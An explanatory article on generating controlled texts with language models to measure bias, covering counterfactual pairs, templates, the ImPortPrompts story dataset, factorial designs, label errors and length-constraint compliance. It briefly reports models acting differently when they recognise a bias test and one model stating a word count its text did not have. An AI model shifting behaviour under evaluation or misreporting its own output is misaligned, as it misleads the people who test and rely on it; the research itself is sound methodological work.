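# Using language models to write controlled test texts for measuring bias, and when such tests mislead

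## What is a bias test set, and why let a language model write one?

A bias test set is a collection of texts that researchers give an AI system to find out whether it treats groups of people differently. The systems here are language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers are trying them out to assess job applications and credit requests and to sort patients, so a difference in treatment can keep someone from getting a job or a loan. People used to write the test sets by hand or copy them from existing sources, but now language models often write them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standardised tests of bias and much else) and found that 31.2% contained model-generated items.

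### From a pair of texts to a score

A tester asks a language model whether a firm should hire a 30-year-old white woman as an accountant. She has an excellent academic record, glowing references and a few years' experience at a small firm, but she would need extensive training. The tester then changes "white" to "Black", leaves every other word the same, and asks the model again. The two texts form a counterfactual pair, which means they are meant to differ only in the demographic cue. A demographic cue is anything in a text that states or suggests a person's group, such as a pronoun, a name or a college.

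The accountant example comes from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023). To measure bias, they divide the model's probability of answering "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get p, then convert p to log odds, log(p/(1−p)). The bias on one pair is the log odds for the Black applicant minus the log odds for the white applicant. Suppose p is 0.80 for the white accountant and 0.75 for the Black one. The log odds are 1.39 and 1.10, so the difference is −0.29. Zero means equal treatment, and a negative number means the model favours the white applicant.

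A gap on a single pair could be due to that particular story. Tamkin and colleagues therefore used 70 decisions, from mortgages to organ transplants, and filled in each with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which makes 9,450 questions. A regression then separated the effects of age, race and gender from the effects of the particular decision. Their "discrimination score" gives each effect relative to a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1.0 would raise a 0.5 chance of a yes to 0.73. For Claude 2.0, the model they tested, the scores were positive for women, non-binary people and people of colour, and negative for people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when a name implied the person's race than when the question stated it.

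The accountant's story is a test text, which researchers give to a model to measure how it behaves. The model being measured is the evaluated model, and the model that writes the test texts is the generator. A judge model is a language model that labels or scores texts or answers. Researchers need one when the evaluated model replies with a paragraph instead of a one-word answer. In research on stories, a character is a person, not a letter or symbol, so "character count" means the number of people in the story. *Show, Don't Tell* (Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way for ImPortPrompts, its dataset of 2,000 generated stories.

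### Templates, hand-written pairs and their critics

For years researchers made controlled texts from templates, which are sentences with gaps. In the well-known template "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD]", a program fills the first gap with "my son" or "my daughter", and software that rates how positive a text is should rate both sentences alike. A program can produce thousands of test texts in seconds from one template and two word lists.

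For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to write the pairs, because they wanted more variety than templates allow. A worker wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and swapped in an advantaged group. In one pair, alcoholics live in trailer parks in the first sentence and in mansions in the second. Other workers checked the pairs, and 1,508 remained. Models at the time filled in missing words and did not hold conversations, so the test compares the probability a model assigns to the words the two sentences share, given the words that differ. The score is the percentage of pairs in which that probability is higher for the more stereotyping sentence. An unbiased model should score 50%. The three models in the study scored between 60.5% and 67.0%.

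*BBQ* (2021) is a question-answering benchmark with items its authors wrote themselves, covering nine social dimensions such as race and age. Some items give enough context to answer the question. In the rest, the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks the stereotyped person has shown bias.

These sets gave researchers control, but critics soon questioned how good that control was. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked samples from four benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, against a list of pitfalls. They judged 58% of the items in the best benchmark free of pitfalls, compared with 3% in CrowS-Pairs and none in one part of StereoSet. Some faults were typing errors, but others were more serious. In one pair, "He is Asian and nerdy" becomes "She is white and outgoing", which changes race, gender and personality together,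 so no one can tell which change affected the model's response.

A second criticism was that results depend on how the templates are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded existing templates without changing their meaning. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model RoBERTa linked 21.74% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. The figure was 66.52% in the past tense and 6.09% with "can be described as". Across four tasks, the effect of rewording on the average bias measure ranged from an 81% fall to a 162% rise. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that equally harmless changes to two other benchmarks changed how models ranked. The template's own words may be part of the problem. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022)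 reports higher measured bias from a template with "desired", the more masculine word, than from one with "wanted".

That evidence comes from older models, and newer checks have found smaller effects. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), 17.1% of answers changed at least once across five equivalent wordings of a question. Part of that is ordinary randomness, since 6.3% of answers changed across three runs of an identical prompt, compared with 10.5% across three different wordings. The ranking of the models stayed mostly stable, with some changes in the middle. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) examines whether developers have trained models to pass a test only in its published wording. Two commercial models rated places on matters such as the intelligence of the residents, and neither showed less bias under the original template than under four rewordings. The main change was in the refusal rate of one of them,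 GPT-6 Luna, which in one setting rose from 10% to 61% when the rating scale was reversed. Wording therefore still affects scores, though in current models it seems to change their level more than the ranking of the models.

The complaint that templates sound artificial is less outdated. Seshadri and colleagues point out that a fill-in-the-blank sentence is usually very short and expresses a single idea. Real job applications and stories are longer and contain several ideas.

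### Text taken from the world

One remedy is to use text that people wrote for their own purposes. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) takes 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, has models continue them, and scores the continuations for sentiment, toxicity and other qualities. These openings are natural but hard to compare. Men and women on Wikipedia tend to have different professions, so *BOLD* restricts its gender comparison to actors. Even then, the openings differ in more than gender. "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who" begins a biography, while "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye" starts in the middle of a career, so gender is only one possible reason for any difference between their continuations.

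A large sample averages out random differences but not systematic ones. If Wikipedia's editors write differently about women than about men, sampling more openings won't remove that difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that a researcher may then be unable to tell the model's bias from the bias of the source.

Suitable stories are even harder to find. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) describes 300,000 stories that users of the forum Reddit wrote in response to short prompts. Their subjects range from apocalyptic wars to everyday life with a twist. Some are told in the first person, and others in the third person with one or more protagonists. A researcher who needs ten-sentence stories with three characters and no hint of anyone's gender would have to discard nearly all of them.

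Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, describe a trade-off between control and realism. Artificial prompts isolate the effect of the group mentioned but don't resemble what users type. In natural text, topic, syntax and plot vary along with the group, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

### What a generator promises

A language model might ease that trade-off, because researchers can tell it what to hold fixed. They do this with constraints, which are plain-language instructions in the prompt that the text must satisfy, such as "exactly three characters". *BiasTestGPT*, by Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), made an early case for the method. A user lists social groups and attributes, such as male and female names, and career and family words. ChatGPT writes a natural sentence containing one group term and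 one attribute term, then a matching sentence for the other group. The paper presents 7,236 sentences generated this way and describes the method as cheaper than paying crowd workers and less stilted than templates. An expert on stereotypes in medicine, for example, can also request sentences about a bias that has no test set yet.

Tamkin and colleagues had further reasons for using a language model. They call audits of real applications the gold standard, but such audits are expensive, and no one can audit a use that does not exist yet. Experiments on real people also raise privacy and ethical problems. Writing about invented people avoids the privacy problem.

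Using language models to write the texts has not eliminated templates. In both the Tamkin and the Elbouanani study, the model writes a text with a gap in it, and a program fills the gap as before. The advantage is more and richer texts. Older sets often had fewer than ten templates, so one odd verb could skew the result. Elbouanani and colleagues generated about 1,000 for each task, in a journalistic style, and wrote their instructions so that each sentence contains enough evidence to determine the correct answer. In one, X publishes an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for verification. The correct label is "not credible" whichever country X is, so a model that rates Sweden as more credible than Algeria has used the name instead of the evidence. Averaging over a thousand wordings reduces the effect of any single odd wording, but not of patterns that run through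 everything a generator writes. Zhang and colleagues also caution that generated text may lack the richness and unpredictability of natural text.

### Text as input and text as output

Researchers use generated text for two different purposes that are often confused. In the hiring example, the text is input, and the bias score measures how another model (or the same model in a separate run) responds to it. In other studies, the generated text is output, and researchers measure the bias in the text itself, without needing a second model to read it. For example, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation. If a model makes nearly all the future physicians boys and nearly all the future secretaries girls, the stories themselves show its bias.

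The distinction determines what counts as a fault. Suppose a generator tends to make its clever characters men. A researcher studying what the generator writes would report that tendency as a finding. But it is a fault if the texts are meant to test how another model judges men and women, because gender and cleverness are correlated in them.

### Three kinds of validity

A test can be natural, varied and cheap without supporting the conclusions people draw from it. It also needs construct validity, which means that it measures the concept it claims to measure. Nangia and colleagues built their sentence pairs to capture stereotypes about disadvantaged groups, but Blodgett and colleagues point to a pair in which a man has a feeling that the horse he bet on will win, and the horse is Scottish in one sentence and American in the other. Whichever sentence the model gives a higher probability,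 the result counts toward the score, though the pair concerns no disadvantaged group. Anyone reading the pair can spot this problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a statistical check: tests of similar concepts should correlate, and more strongly than tests of different concepts.

A test has internal validity if the change the researcher made, and nothing that came along with it, caused the difference in answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists wording, length and language among the things that often change too. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence in each question, 14.1% of the answers changed, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The paraphrase works like a placebo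 in a drug trial, and here it shows that the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. But when they applied the same kind of control to a task in which models infer people's occupations from short biographies, a clear gender bias remained.

A test has ecological validity if its material resembles the situations its result is meant to describe. Lum and colleagues doubt that many users would ask a model whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at maths, which is in effect a *BBQ* question. This mismatch matters more if models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender.

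A bias test can be easy to recognize even when its documents are realistic. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models sets of four identical applications under names that signal different races, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such requests were for, the models usually answered that they were fairness or bias tests. But the models also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the identical content rather than a response to being tested. To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran then put the names on applications of differing quality. The ties disappeared, but no demographic difference remained significant after statistical correction.

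## How do written constraints produce a controlled story?

ImPortPrompts began as test material for a reading task. A program receives a story and the name of one of its characters, and must decide whether the text portrays that character's intellect, appearance and power each as low, neutral or high. Fiction seldom states these traits outright. Jaipersaud and colleagues illustrate the task with a few lines about Sarah, who mutters algorithms at her keyboard and breaks through a firewall within minutes. Nobody calls Sarah intelligent, but the correct answer is "high" for intellect and "neutral" for appearance and power.

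Existing story benchmarks were poorly suited to the task because their labels were based on explicit behaviour and their stories had many protagonists but few antagonists or victims. The researchers therefore had GPT and Claude models write 2,000 new stories to specification.

### The specification

Each story starts from a specification, which the researchers complete before the generator writes anything.

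| Constraint | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Number of characters | exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Length | 5, 10, 15 or 20 sentences |
| Role of each character | protagonist, antagonist or victim |
| Portrayal of each character | low, neutral or high, separately for intellect, appearance and power |
| Manner of portrayal | through actions, decisions and interactions, without any of 30 banned words |
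| Demographic information | none, whether stated or implied |
| Genre and title | a random pick from 10 genres with 5 titles each |

Intellect here means logical and conceptual ability. Appearance includes clothing as well as physical features, and power means influence, control or authority. "Neutral" means that the text gives too little information to judge, not that the character falls in the middle of the scale, so no label fits a character whom the story clearly shows to be of average intelligence. If a character changes, the end of the story counts most, so someone who starts out powerful and loses everything is low in power.

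The banned words come in three groups of ten. The appearance and power groups include opposites, such as "gorgeous" and "hideous" or "powerful" and "powerless", but the words for intellect, from "brilliant" to "logical", are all favourable. So a generator could call a character foolish without using a banned word, though it would still break the general rule against explicit description.

The stories must leave out demographic information because a later experiment inserts it. Characters therefore go by labels such as "Protagonist1" and the pronoun "they", and the generator must omit signs of race, religion, politics and disability. This constraint can conflict with a story's title. Two of the 50 titles are "The Misadventures of Tom" and "The Samurai's Honor", and it is hard to write a story that fits either one without revealing Tom's gender or the samurai's culture.

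### What "given the constraints" means

Jaipersaud and colleagues write the generation step as x ~ p(· | C), where x is the story, C is the specification, and p is the generator, treated as a probability distribution over all the texts it might write. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", the dot stands for any possible text, and the bar means "given". A second draw with the same C will usually produce a different story. The researchers also split C into two parts, C = (y, C′), where y is the set of portrayal labels and C′ is everything else.

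In probability theory, the bar in P(story | constraint) has a strict meaning, which prompting only approximates. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines conditioning as drawing only texts that satisfy the constraint while preserving their relative probabilities. If a model without the constraint writes twice as many three-character stories about weddings as about murders, strict conditioning on "three characters" would keep that two-to-one ratio.

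The simplest way to meet the strict definition is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and keeps only the drafts that qualify. If Z is the chance that a draft qualifies, each accepted story takes 1/Z drafts on average. For a specification as detailed as this one, Z would be tiny. If one free draft in 100,000 qualified, 2,000 stories would take about 200 million drafts.

Prompting takes far less work, because the model generates text with the constraints already in its prompt. In *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints*, Cao, Holt and colleagues (2024) asked a Llama 2 model for sentences in which "hit" means "strike". One of the results was "Joe hit me with his car." They found that prompting works surprisingly well for simple constraints on meaning, but that grammar is harder to specify this way. In their comparison, sentences written by experts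 were more natural and typical than those from automated methods, though the automated ones were good enough for many uses.

A prompt makes suitable texts more likely without guaranteeing them, and it can also change features that it doesn't mention. A request that mentions victims and power may produce darker plots than the model would otherwise generate for a cast of three, which would change the ratio of weddings to murders. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) uses a more exact notation for its 10,000 generated course reviews. It puts the prompt to the right of the conditioning bar, and the prompt combines the labels, the context and a standing instruction.

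Software can also enforce a constraint during writing, by blocking any next word that would break it. That would work for the 30 banned words, but blocking can leave the model with no good way to finish a sentence. Lipkin and colleagues give an example in which no word may exceed five letters. The model writes "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and gets stuck, because the software checks each step without looking ahead. Such software also couldn't enforce the rule that power must show through actions, since nobody can judge that from half a sentence.

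ImPortPrompts combines prompting with rejection. The prompt makes suitable stories common, and the researchers then discard stories that fail their checks.

### Who gets which role

A short rule assigns the roles. A single character is always the protagonist. Two characters are a protagonist and an antagonist, which gives the story a basic conflict, and a third character is the victim. With four or five, the rule first assigns one of each role and then fills the remaining places at random, so a story can have two victims or three antagonists. (The published pseudocode stores the roles in a set, which can't hold duplicates. Run literally, it would never finish a cast of four, so the authors must mean a list.)

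If the five cast sizes are equally common, the rule makes 40% of all characters protagonists, 33% antagonists and 27% victims. The roles are much more balanced than in the older collections.

### Planning and voting

A model that writes straight through may spend four of its five sentences on the protagonist before the victim appears. To prevent this, Jaipersaud and colleagues borrowed a procedure called tree of thoughts, in which a model produces several candidates at each stage and picks one before going on. They use four prompts:

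1. **Write plans.** The prompt sets out the definitions, roles, portrayals and prohibitions, and requests a high-level plan that satisfies them all.
2. **Vote on a plan.** The model compares several plans, explains which one best satisfies the constraints and promises the most engaging story, and then gives its number.
3. **Write stories.** The model turns the winning plan into a complete story, with the constraints repeated in the prompt.
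4. **Vote on a story.** The model compares the finished stories by the same two criteria.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure and tested it on puzzles and a writing task. In the writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. It wrote five plans, voted five times on which was best, wrote five passages from the chosen plan and voted five times on those. Each passage therefore took 20 outputs, and at that rate 2,000 stories would need 40,000.

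Tree of thoughts improved coherence. GPT-4 rated the passages 7.56 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.93 when the model made a single plan and 6.19 when it wrote directly. In 100 pairs, human readers preferred the tree-of-thoughts passage 41 times and the single-plan passage 21 times, and found the other 38 pairs similar. But a simpler method did about as well. When GPT-4 wrote directly and then revised its draft up to five times, the average was 7.67.

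Jaipersaud and colleagues also expected planning and voting to make stories more likely to satisfy their constraints. That is plausible, but Yao and colleagues didn't test it. They measured only coherence, because GPT-4 already followed their task's constraints most of the time. Their task, which required ending paragraphs with given sentences, was also much easier than conveying nine portrayal labels without naming any of them.

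Voting affects a test set in two ways. First, the voting model weighs how well a story follows the constraints against how engaging it is, with no instruction on how much each counts. A lively story with one wrong label could beat a dull one that gets everything right, and if every candidate breaks a constraint, one of them still wins. Second, voting selects the final story from several candidates, so the story is no longer a simple draw from p(· | C). Traits the voting model rates as engaging will be more common in the dataset than in the generator's ordinary output.

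### One specification and one story

The specification and story below are invented examples and do not come from the dataset. The story must be a mystery titled "The Hidden Clue" with three characters and five sentences.

| Character | Intellect | Appearance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist1 | high | neutral | low |
| Antagonist1 | low | neutral | high |
| Victim1 | neutral | high | low |

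> Antagonist1 owned the auction house, so when the silver clock vanished, the guards searched only the lockers Antagonist1 pointed to. Before midnight, Antagonist1 fired Victim1, whom photographers often stopped in the street, for the theft. Protagonist1, who swept the floors and had to ask before opening a window, studied the dust on the empty shelf and worked out that the clock had left two days earlier, on Victim1's day off. Antagonist1 counted back two days from Thursday, got Sunday, and said nobody steals clocks on a Sunday. The guards nodded, Protagonist1 went back to sweeping, and by morning a stranger had Victim1's job.

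The first sentence gives Antagonist1 high power, since the guards search where Antagonist1 points. The second makes Victim1 a victim with low power, and the photographers suggest good looks. In the third, Protagonist1 shows high intellect by drawing a sound conclusion from dust, but can't open a window without permission. Antagonist1 then miscounts the days and dismisses the evidence, which establishes both low intellect and the role of opponent. The last sentence matters because the label depends on the character's state at the end of the story. If the guards had arrested Antagonist1, the power label would have changed from "high" to "low".

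The neutral labels are correct because the story doesn't describe how Protagonist1 or Antagonist1 looks, or how well Victim1 thinks. It also has five sentences and a hidden clue, with no banned words or gendered pronouns.

A reader might take the second sentence as a sign of influence, because photographers stop famous people as well as beautiful ones. The story may also have too many people in it, since the character count covers everyone depicted, including the guards, the photographers and the stranger. A program that looks for names like "Victim1" will find three characters, while a strict reader will find more. One story prompt in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking for one clearly identifiable protagonist and allowing the story to mention other people.

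### What the design separates and what it ties together

The constraint list doesn't link a character's role to their portrayal or to a genre. A victim can be brilliant and a protagonist dull, so a model can't score well by assuming that heroes are clever.

However, role and cast size vary together, because victims appear only in stories with at least three characters and antagonists only in stories with at least two. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of characters correctly in stories with one or two people and 60% in larger casts, whatever their role. If all cast sizes were equally common, it would score 67% on protagonists, 64% on antagonists and 60% on victims. An analyst who looked only at the roles would conclude that the victim role makes characters harder to label, although the whole gap comes from cast size.

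An analyst can easily fix this comparison by using only stories with three or more characters, where the rule produces the three roles in equal numbers on average. But no analysis can show how a model reads a victim in a one-person or two-person story, because the dataset contains no such stories.

Cast size also affects how much text each character gets. A lone protagonist may have 20 sentences, while five characters in a five-sentence story have one each, and that sentence may have to convey three labels. Combining every story length with every cast size makes the two independent, but the space per character still varies because it is length divided by cast size. Giving each character four sentences would keep that space constant, but larger casts would then have longer stories.

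### Crossing every value with every other

The standard way to keep factors from varying together is a factorial design, which includes every combination of their values. Social scientists use it in surveys, where people judge short descriptions that vary in several attributes at once. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) applies such surveys to language models, with nationality and religion as an example. If most of the people of one nationality in a test also share a religion, a model's judgement of them may depend on either, but including every combination of the two makes it possible to measure their effects separately.

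Combining every role with every cast size would give 3 × 5 = 15 combinations. ImPortPrompts includes 12 of them and lacks the lone antagonist, the lone victim and the victim in a cast of two. The two victim gaps would be easy to fill, because the researchers' definition of a victim includes someone who suffers from adverse circumstances, such as a climber stranded in a storm. A lone antagonist makes less sense, because an antagonist opposes a protagonist.

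Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used a nearly complete design in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They crossed the attributes of freelance software developers, such as skills, experience, daily rate and a first name that suggests gender and ethnicity, to get 10,800 profiles. They also crossed two values each for the recruiter's gender, the firm's size, remote work and full-time work to get 16 project descriptions. They then paired every profile with every project, making 172,800 pairs, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate each pair three times, for a total of 518,400 ratings.

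They too had to rule out impossible combinations. A freelancer with no completed projects can't have a client rating, so they merged project count, rating and badge into five plausible reputation profiles. They also left out Arabic women's names, which are very rare among the platform's developers. This keeps the profiles realistic, but it means they can't tell whether the model treats Arab women differently from Arab men.

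The attributes vary independently in this design, so a difference in average score between two values of an attribute is the effect of that attribute. The design also reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Hoffmann and colleagues found little discrimination on average, but signals of competence such as experience carried different weight for different demographic groups. A study that varied only the name on one fixed profile would have missed this. However, the profiles are less realistic, because skill, experience and pay go together in actual hiring. The researchers accept that their profiles are not representative of real applicants.

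Collecting half a million ratings is practical when a program assembles the profiles from fixed values. Stories take more work, because a model has to plan, write and vote on each one and someone should check the result. Each character has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of portrayal labels. Crossing one character's sets with three roles, five cast sizes and four lengths takes 27 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 1,620 stories, at one story per combination. That would account for most of ImPortPrompts, even without varying genre, and adding the 50 titles raises the number to 81,000. Crossing the labels of all five characters in a large cast gives 27⁵, or more than 14 million, combinations for one title, one length and one set of roles.

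Researchers usually test only some combinations of factors. The simplest option is to change one factor at a time from a fixed starting point, but *BiAxisBias* notes that its own 18 conditions of this kind cannot reveal interactions between factors. To look for interactions, the paper tested every combination of task, perspective, role and sentiment in a 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 grid. The largest two-way interaction was between task and sentiment.

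Another option is to draw combinations at random. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, estimates that testing every combination of its factors would take millions of evaluations per model. It instead uses 300 sampled configurations in each experimental block and applies each to 62 test items. That is enough to estimate average effects, but not every interaction. Aperstein and Apartsin likewise draw the labels of a course review separately from its context and style, so the same complaint about workload appears in reviews of different courses by different kinds of student.

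Random draws would also have worked for ImPortPrompts. It lacks some combinations because a rule makes role depend on cast size, and a larger sample under the same rule would lack them too. If the researchers had drawn each character's role independently, 2,000 stories would have included plenty of lone victims, though some plots would have been odd.

A third option is to fix the number of characters. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) uses separate prompts for one-character and two-character stories, each with a ten-sentence limit. This keeps cast size from confounding comparisons within each set, but the results don't cover larger casts.

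### Assigned labels

A dataset for a reading test needs correct answers, and usually people supply them by reading and labeling each text. In ImPortPrompts, the researchers choose the labels first, then tell the generator to write a story that fits them. Because of that instruction, the assigned labels are counted as the correct answers. In the notation above, y is part of C before x exists.

With written constraints, nobody has to read the stories to label them, which saves a lot of work. If the average story has three characters, 2,000 stories carry about 18,000 portrayal labels. The researchers can also decide how often each label occurs, so they can make rare combinations, such as a powerful but dim-witted victim, as common as they like. And the labels don't depend on a human reader's stereotypes about who seems clever.

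The method assumes that the generator followed the prompt, so that a careful reader who knows the definitions would assign the same labels. This assumption may not hold even in the example of Sarah. Its label for power is "neutral", but the definition of power includes control that a character acquires, and Sarah has just taken control of someone else's computer system.

Monfared, Flek and Karimi (2026), in *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents*, measured how often generated text keeps its assigned labels. They had Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, write restaurant reviews that expressed a given sentiment about given items, such as a positive view of the soup. A second model, trained on real reviews, then predicted the labels from the text. When this model was given the item, its predicted sentiment matched the assigned one in 73% of cases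 with plain prompting, and in 80% when the generated text first had to pass a verification step. When it had to identify both the items and the sentiments, the figures were 18% and 34%.

Some of those mismatches are the judge's mistakes, since similar models also make errors on real reviews. The 73% figure is more relevant here because choosing between negative, neutral and positive for a known item resembles choosing between low, neutral and high for a known character. Stronger generators should do better, but portraying a character implicitly is also harder than writing an opinion about food.

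Wrong labels lower the score of an accurate model. Suppose 80% of the assigned labels fit their stories and the evaluated model judges 90% of portrayals correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model agrees with the assigned label about 73% of the time. Label and model are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in the same way in 1%. A model that judged every portrayal correctly would score 80%.

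Wrong labels don't necessarily create a false difference between groups. If a researcher puts different demographic cues into the same story, a wrong label is equally wrong in every version. Under the same assumptions, a true accuracy gap of ten points between two groups would be measured as seven, so the test would understate the bias.

Errors that depend on the content of the story do more damage. For example, a victim's assigned power may be "high", but in many plots victims lose their position. If the generator writes such a plot, the correct label under the definitions is "low", but the answer key still has "high". A model that labels the story correctly is then marked wrong, and across many stories it will seem to underrate the power of victims.

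Aperstein and Apartsin found that generated labels often don't match the text. They used a second model to score how well each review supports its labels, so they could remove the worst cases. They also shuffled the labels among the reviews and retrained a classifier. Its score on a measure that combines missed and false labels fell from 0.276 to 0.182, so the original labels carried information. But shuffling can show only that labels are better than chance, and it would not expose an error that always affects the same kind of character. To find such errors, a reader has to compare the story with its label. People did this for a random 100 of the 2,000 ImPortPrompts stories.

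## How well do models obey limits on length and number of characters?

A few lines of code can count sentences, words or labels such as "Victim1", and can search for banned words as long as the search catches forms like "powerfully". A person or a judge model has to judge whether a character is really an antagonist, whether an action implies intelligence, or whether a detail gives away someone's religion. Checking the number of characters takes both, because a count of labels misses unlabelled characters such as the guards in the auction-house story.

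When code can check whether a text follows an instruction, it is a better choice than a judge model. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models writing tasks with up to ten instructions, all of which code could check. When there were five instructions, the code found that 57% of responses followed them all, while GPT-4o judged that 82% did.

### Why a model misses an exact length

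A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without a built-in count of words or sentences. To end a story after exactly ten sentences, it has to determine from the text so far that it has written nine, and it must have paced the plot so that one more sentence can finish it. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) separates errors in identifying the units being counted, counting them and planning the text.

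Models have some ability to count. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) traces this ability to three attention heads, components that draw information from earlier in the text. When the prompt states a target length, these heads track how far the current position is from that length.

A model's own statement that it wrote ten sentences is poor evidence that it did. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three small open models write summaries, then showed each model its own summaries and asked how long they were. The errors were larger for longer summaries. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked models to add a word count at the end of their answers. One of them, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number even when the text was a different length.

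### What helps

The most direct remedy is to put the count into the text, where the model can read it. Xiao and colleagues asked models for an exact number of sentences, from 5 to 30, and interrupted them after each sentence to insert a running total. This raised the share of cases with exactly the right number from 16–47% to 48–98%, depending on the model and task.

A tester who can only write prompts can ask the model to number its sentences or words. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that requires numbered sentences, each on its own line. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model put a descending number before every word, as in "<5>Hello, <4>world!", so the text shows how many words remain. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), the model counts words while drafting and makes the text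 fluent in a separate pass. That pass can change the length, so a tester should count the words in the final version.

Planning has mixed results. In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, generating text in two stages instead of one reduced the length error of three models, including GPT-4o, but increased that of GPT-4o mini. An outline that assigns each sentence a purpose would address length more directly than the high-level plans Jaipersaud and colleagues ask for.

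Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can also draft a text, check its length and try again. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this, and it partly worked for short texts but failed for long ones. Turning reasoning on raised Claude's score for exact lengths from 55.4 to 61.3 out of 100, but the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the ordinary version, at 44.0 compared with 48.4.

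Revision seems to help too, though the evidence comes from programming. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that models followed instructions up to about 8% better when they edited code over several turns than when they had to satisfy all the instructions in one pass.

Developers can also train models on constraints that code can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded a small model, Tülu 3, whenever it met such a constraint. Its score on unfamiliar constraints about sentences rose from 13.3% to 36.7%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task, so they might write test stories that are the right length but dull.

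### Scores for length

*LIFEBench* tests 26 models on target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. A text of exactly the right length scores 100, one that is 10% too long scores 82, and one that is 10% too short scores 61. When the instruction required an exact length, o3-mini did best with an average of 75.4, and 23 models scored below 60. Upper limits were much easier to follow. With "at most" instructions, o3-mini scored 99.5 and 19 models scored above 90.

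The averages include very long texts, so they understate how well the models would do on short stories. At 15 words a sentence, an ImPortPrompts story has 75 to 300 words. For targets up to 128 words, o3-mini always scored above 80, and from 256 to 2,048 words it stayed above 70.

Newer models still miss exact word counts, even small ones. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked thirteen models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 met the count 82.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, 62.7%. The wording of the request made a large difference. Across eleven models, answers met the count 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", but 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Even a positive instruction was less effective when the number came at the end of the sentence.

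Models obey length limits much more often when given a range instead of an exact count. Six of the models met a range of 8 to 12 words 89% of the time but averaged only 47% on exact counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 58% on exact counts to 100% on the range. Few bias tests need exactly ten sentences, so a test builder loses little by asking for nine to eleven.

Long documents remain a problem for some recent models. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) told sixteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to keep military planning briefs within 3,000 words, and the researchers cut off any excess. The models wrote at least 480 briefs, and only 285 were under the limit.

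A story that misses its length limit has the same length in every version, so the error, like a wrong label, cannot explain a difference between versions. It can mislead a tester who compares different stories, for instance if stories with victims are regularly too long.

### Meeting every constraint at once

Suppose a story must satisfy ten constraints, and the generator meets each one 95% of the time. If failures are independent, about 60% of stories (0.95¹⁰) will satisfy all ten. For 90% of stories to satisfy all ten, the generator would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time.

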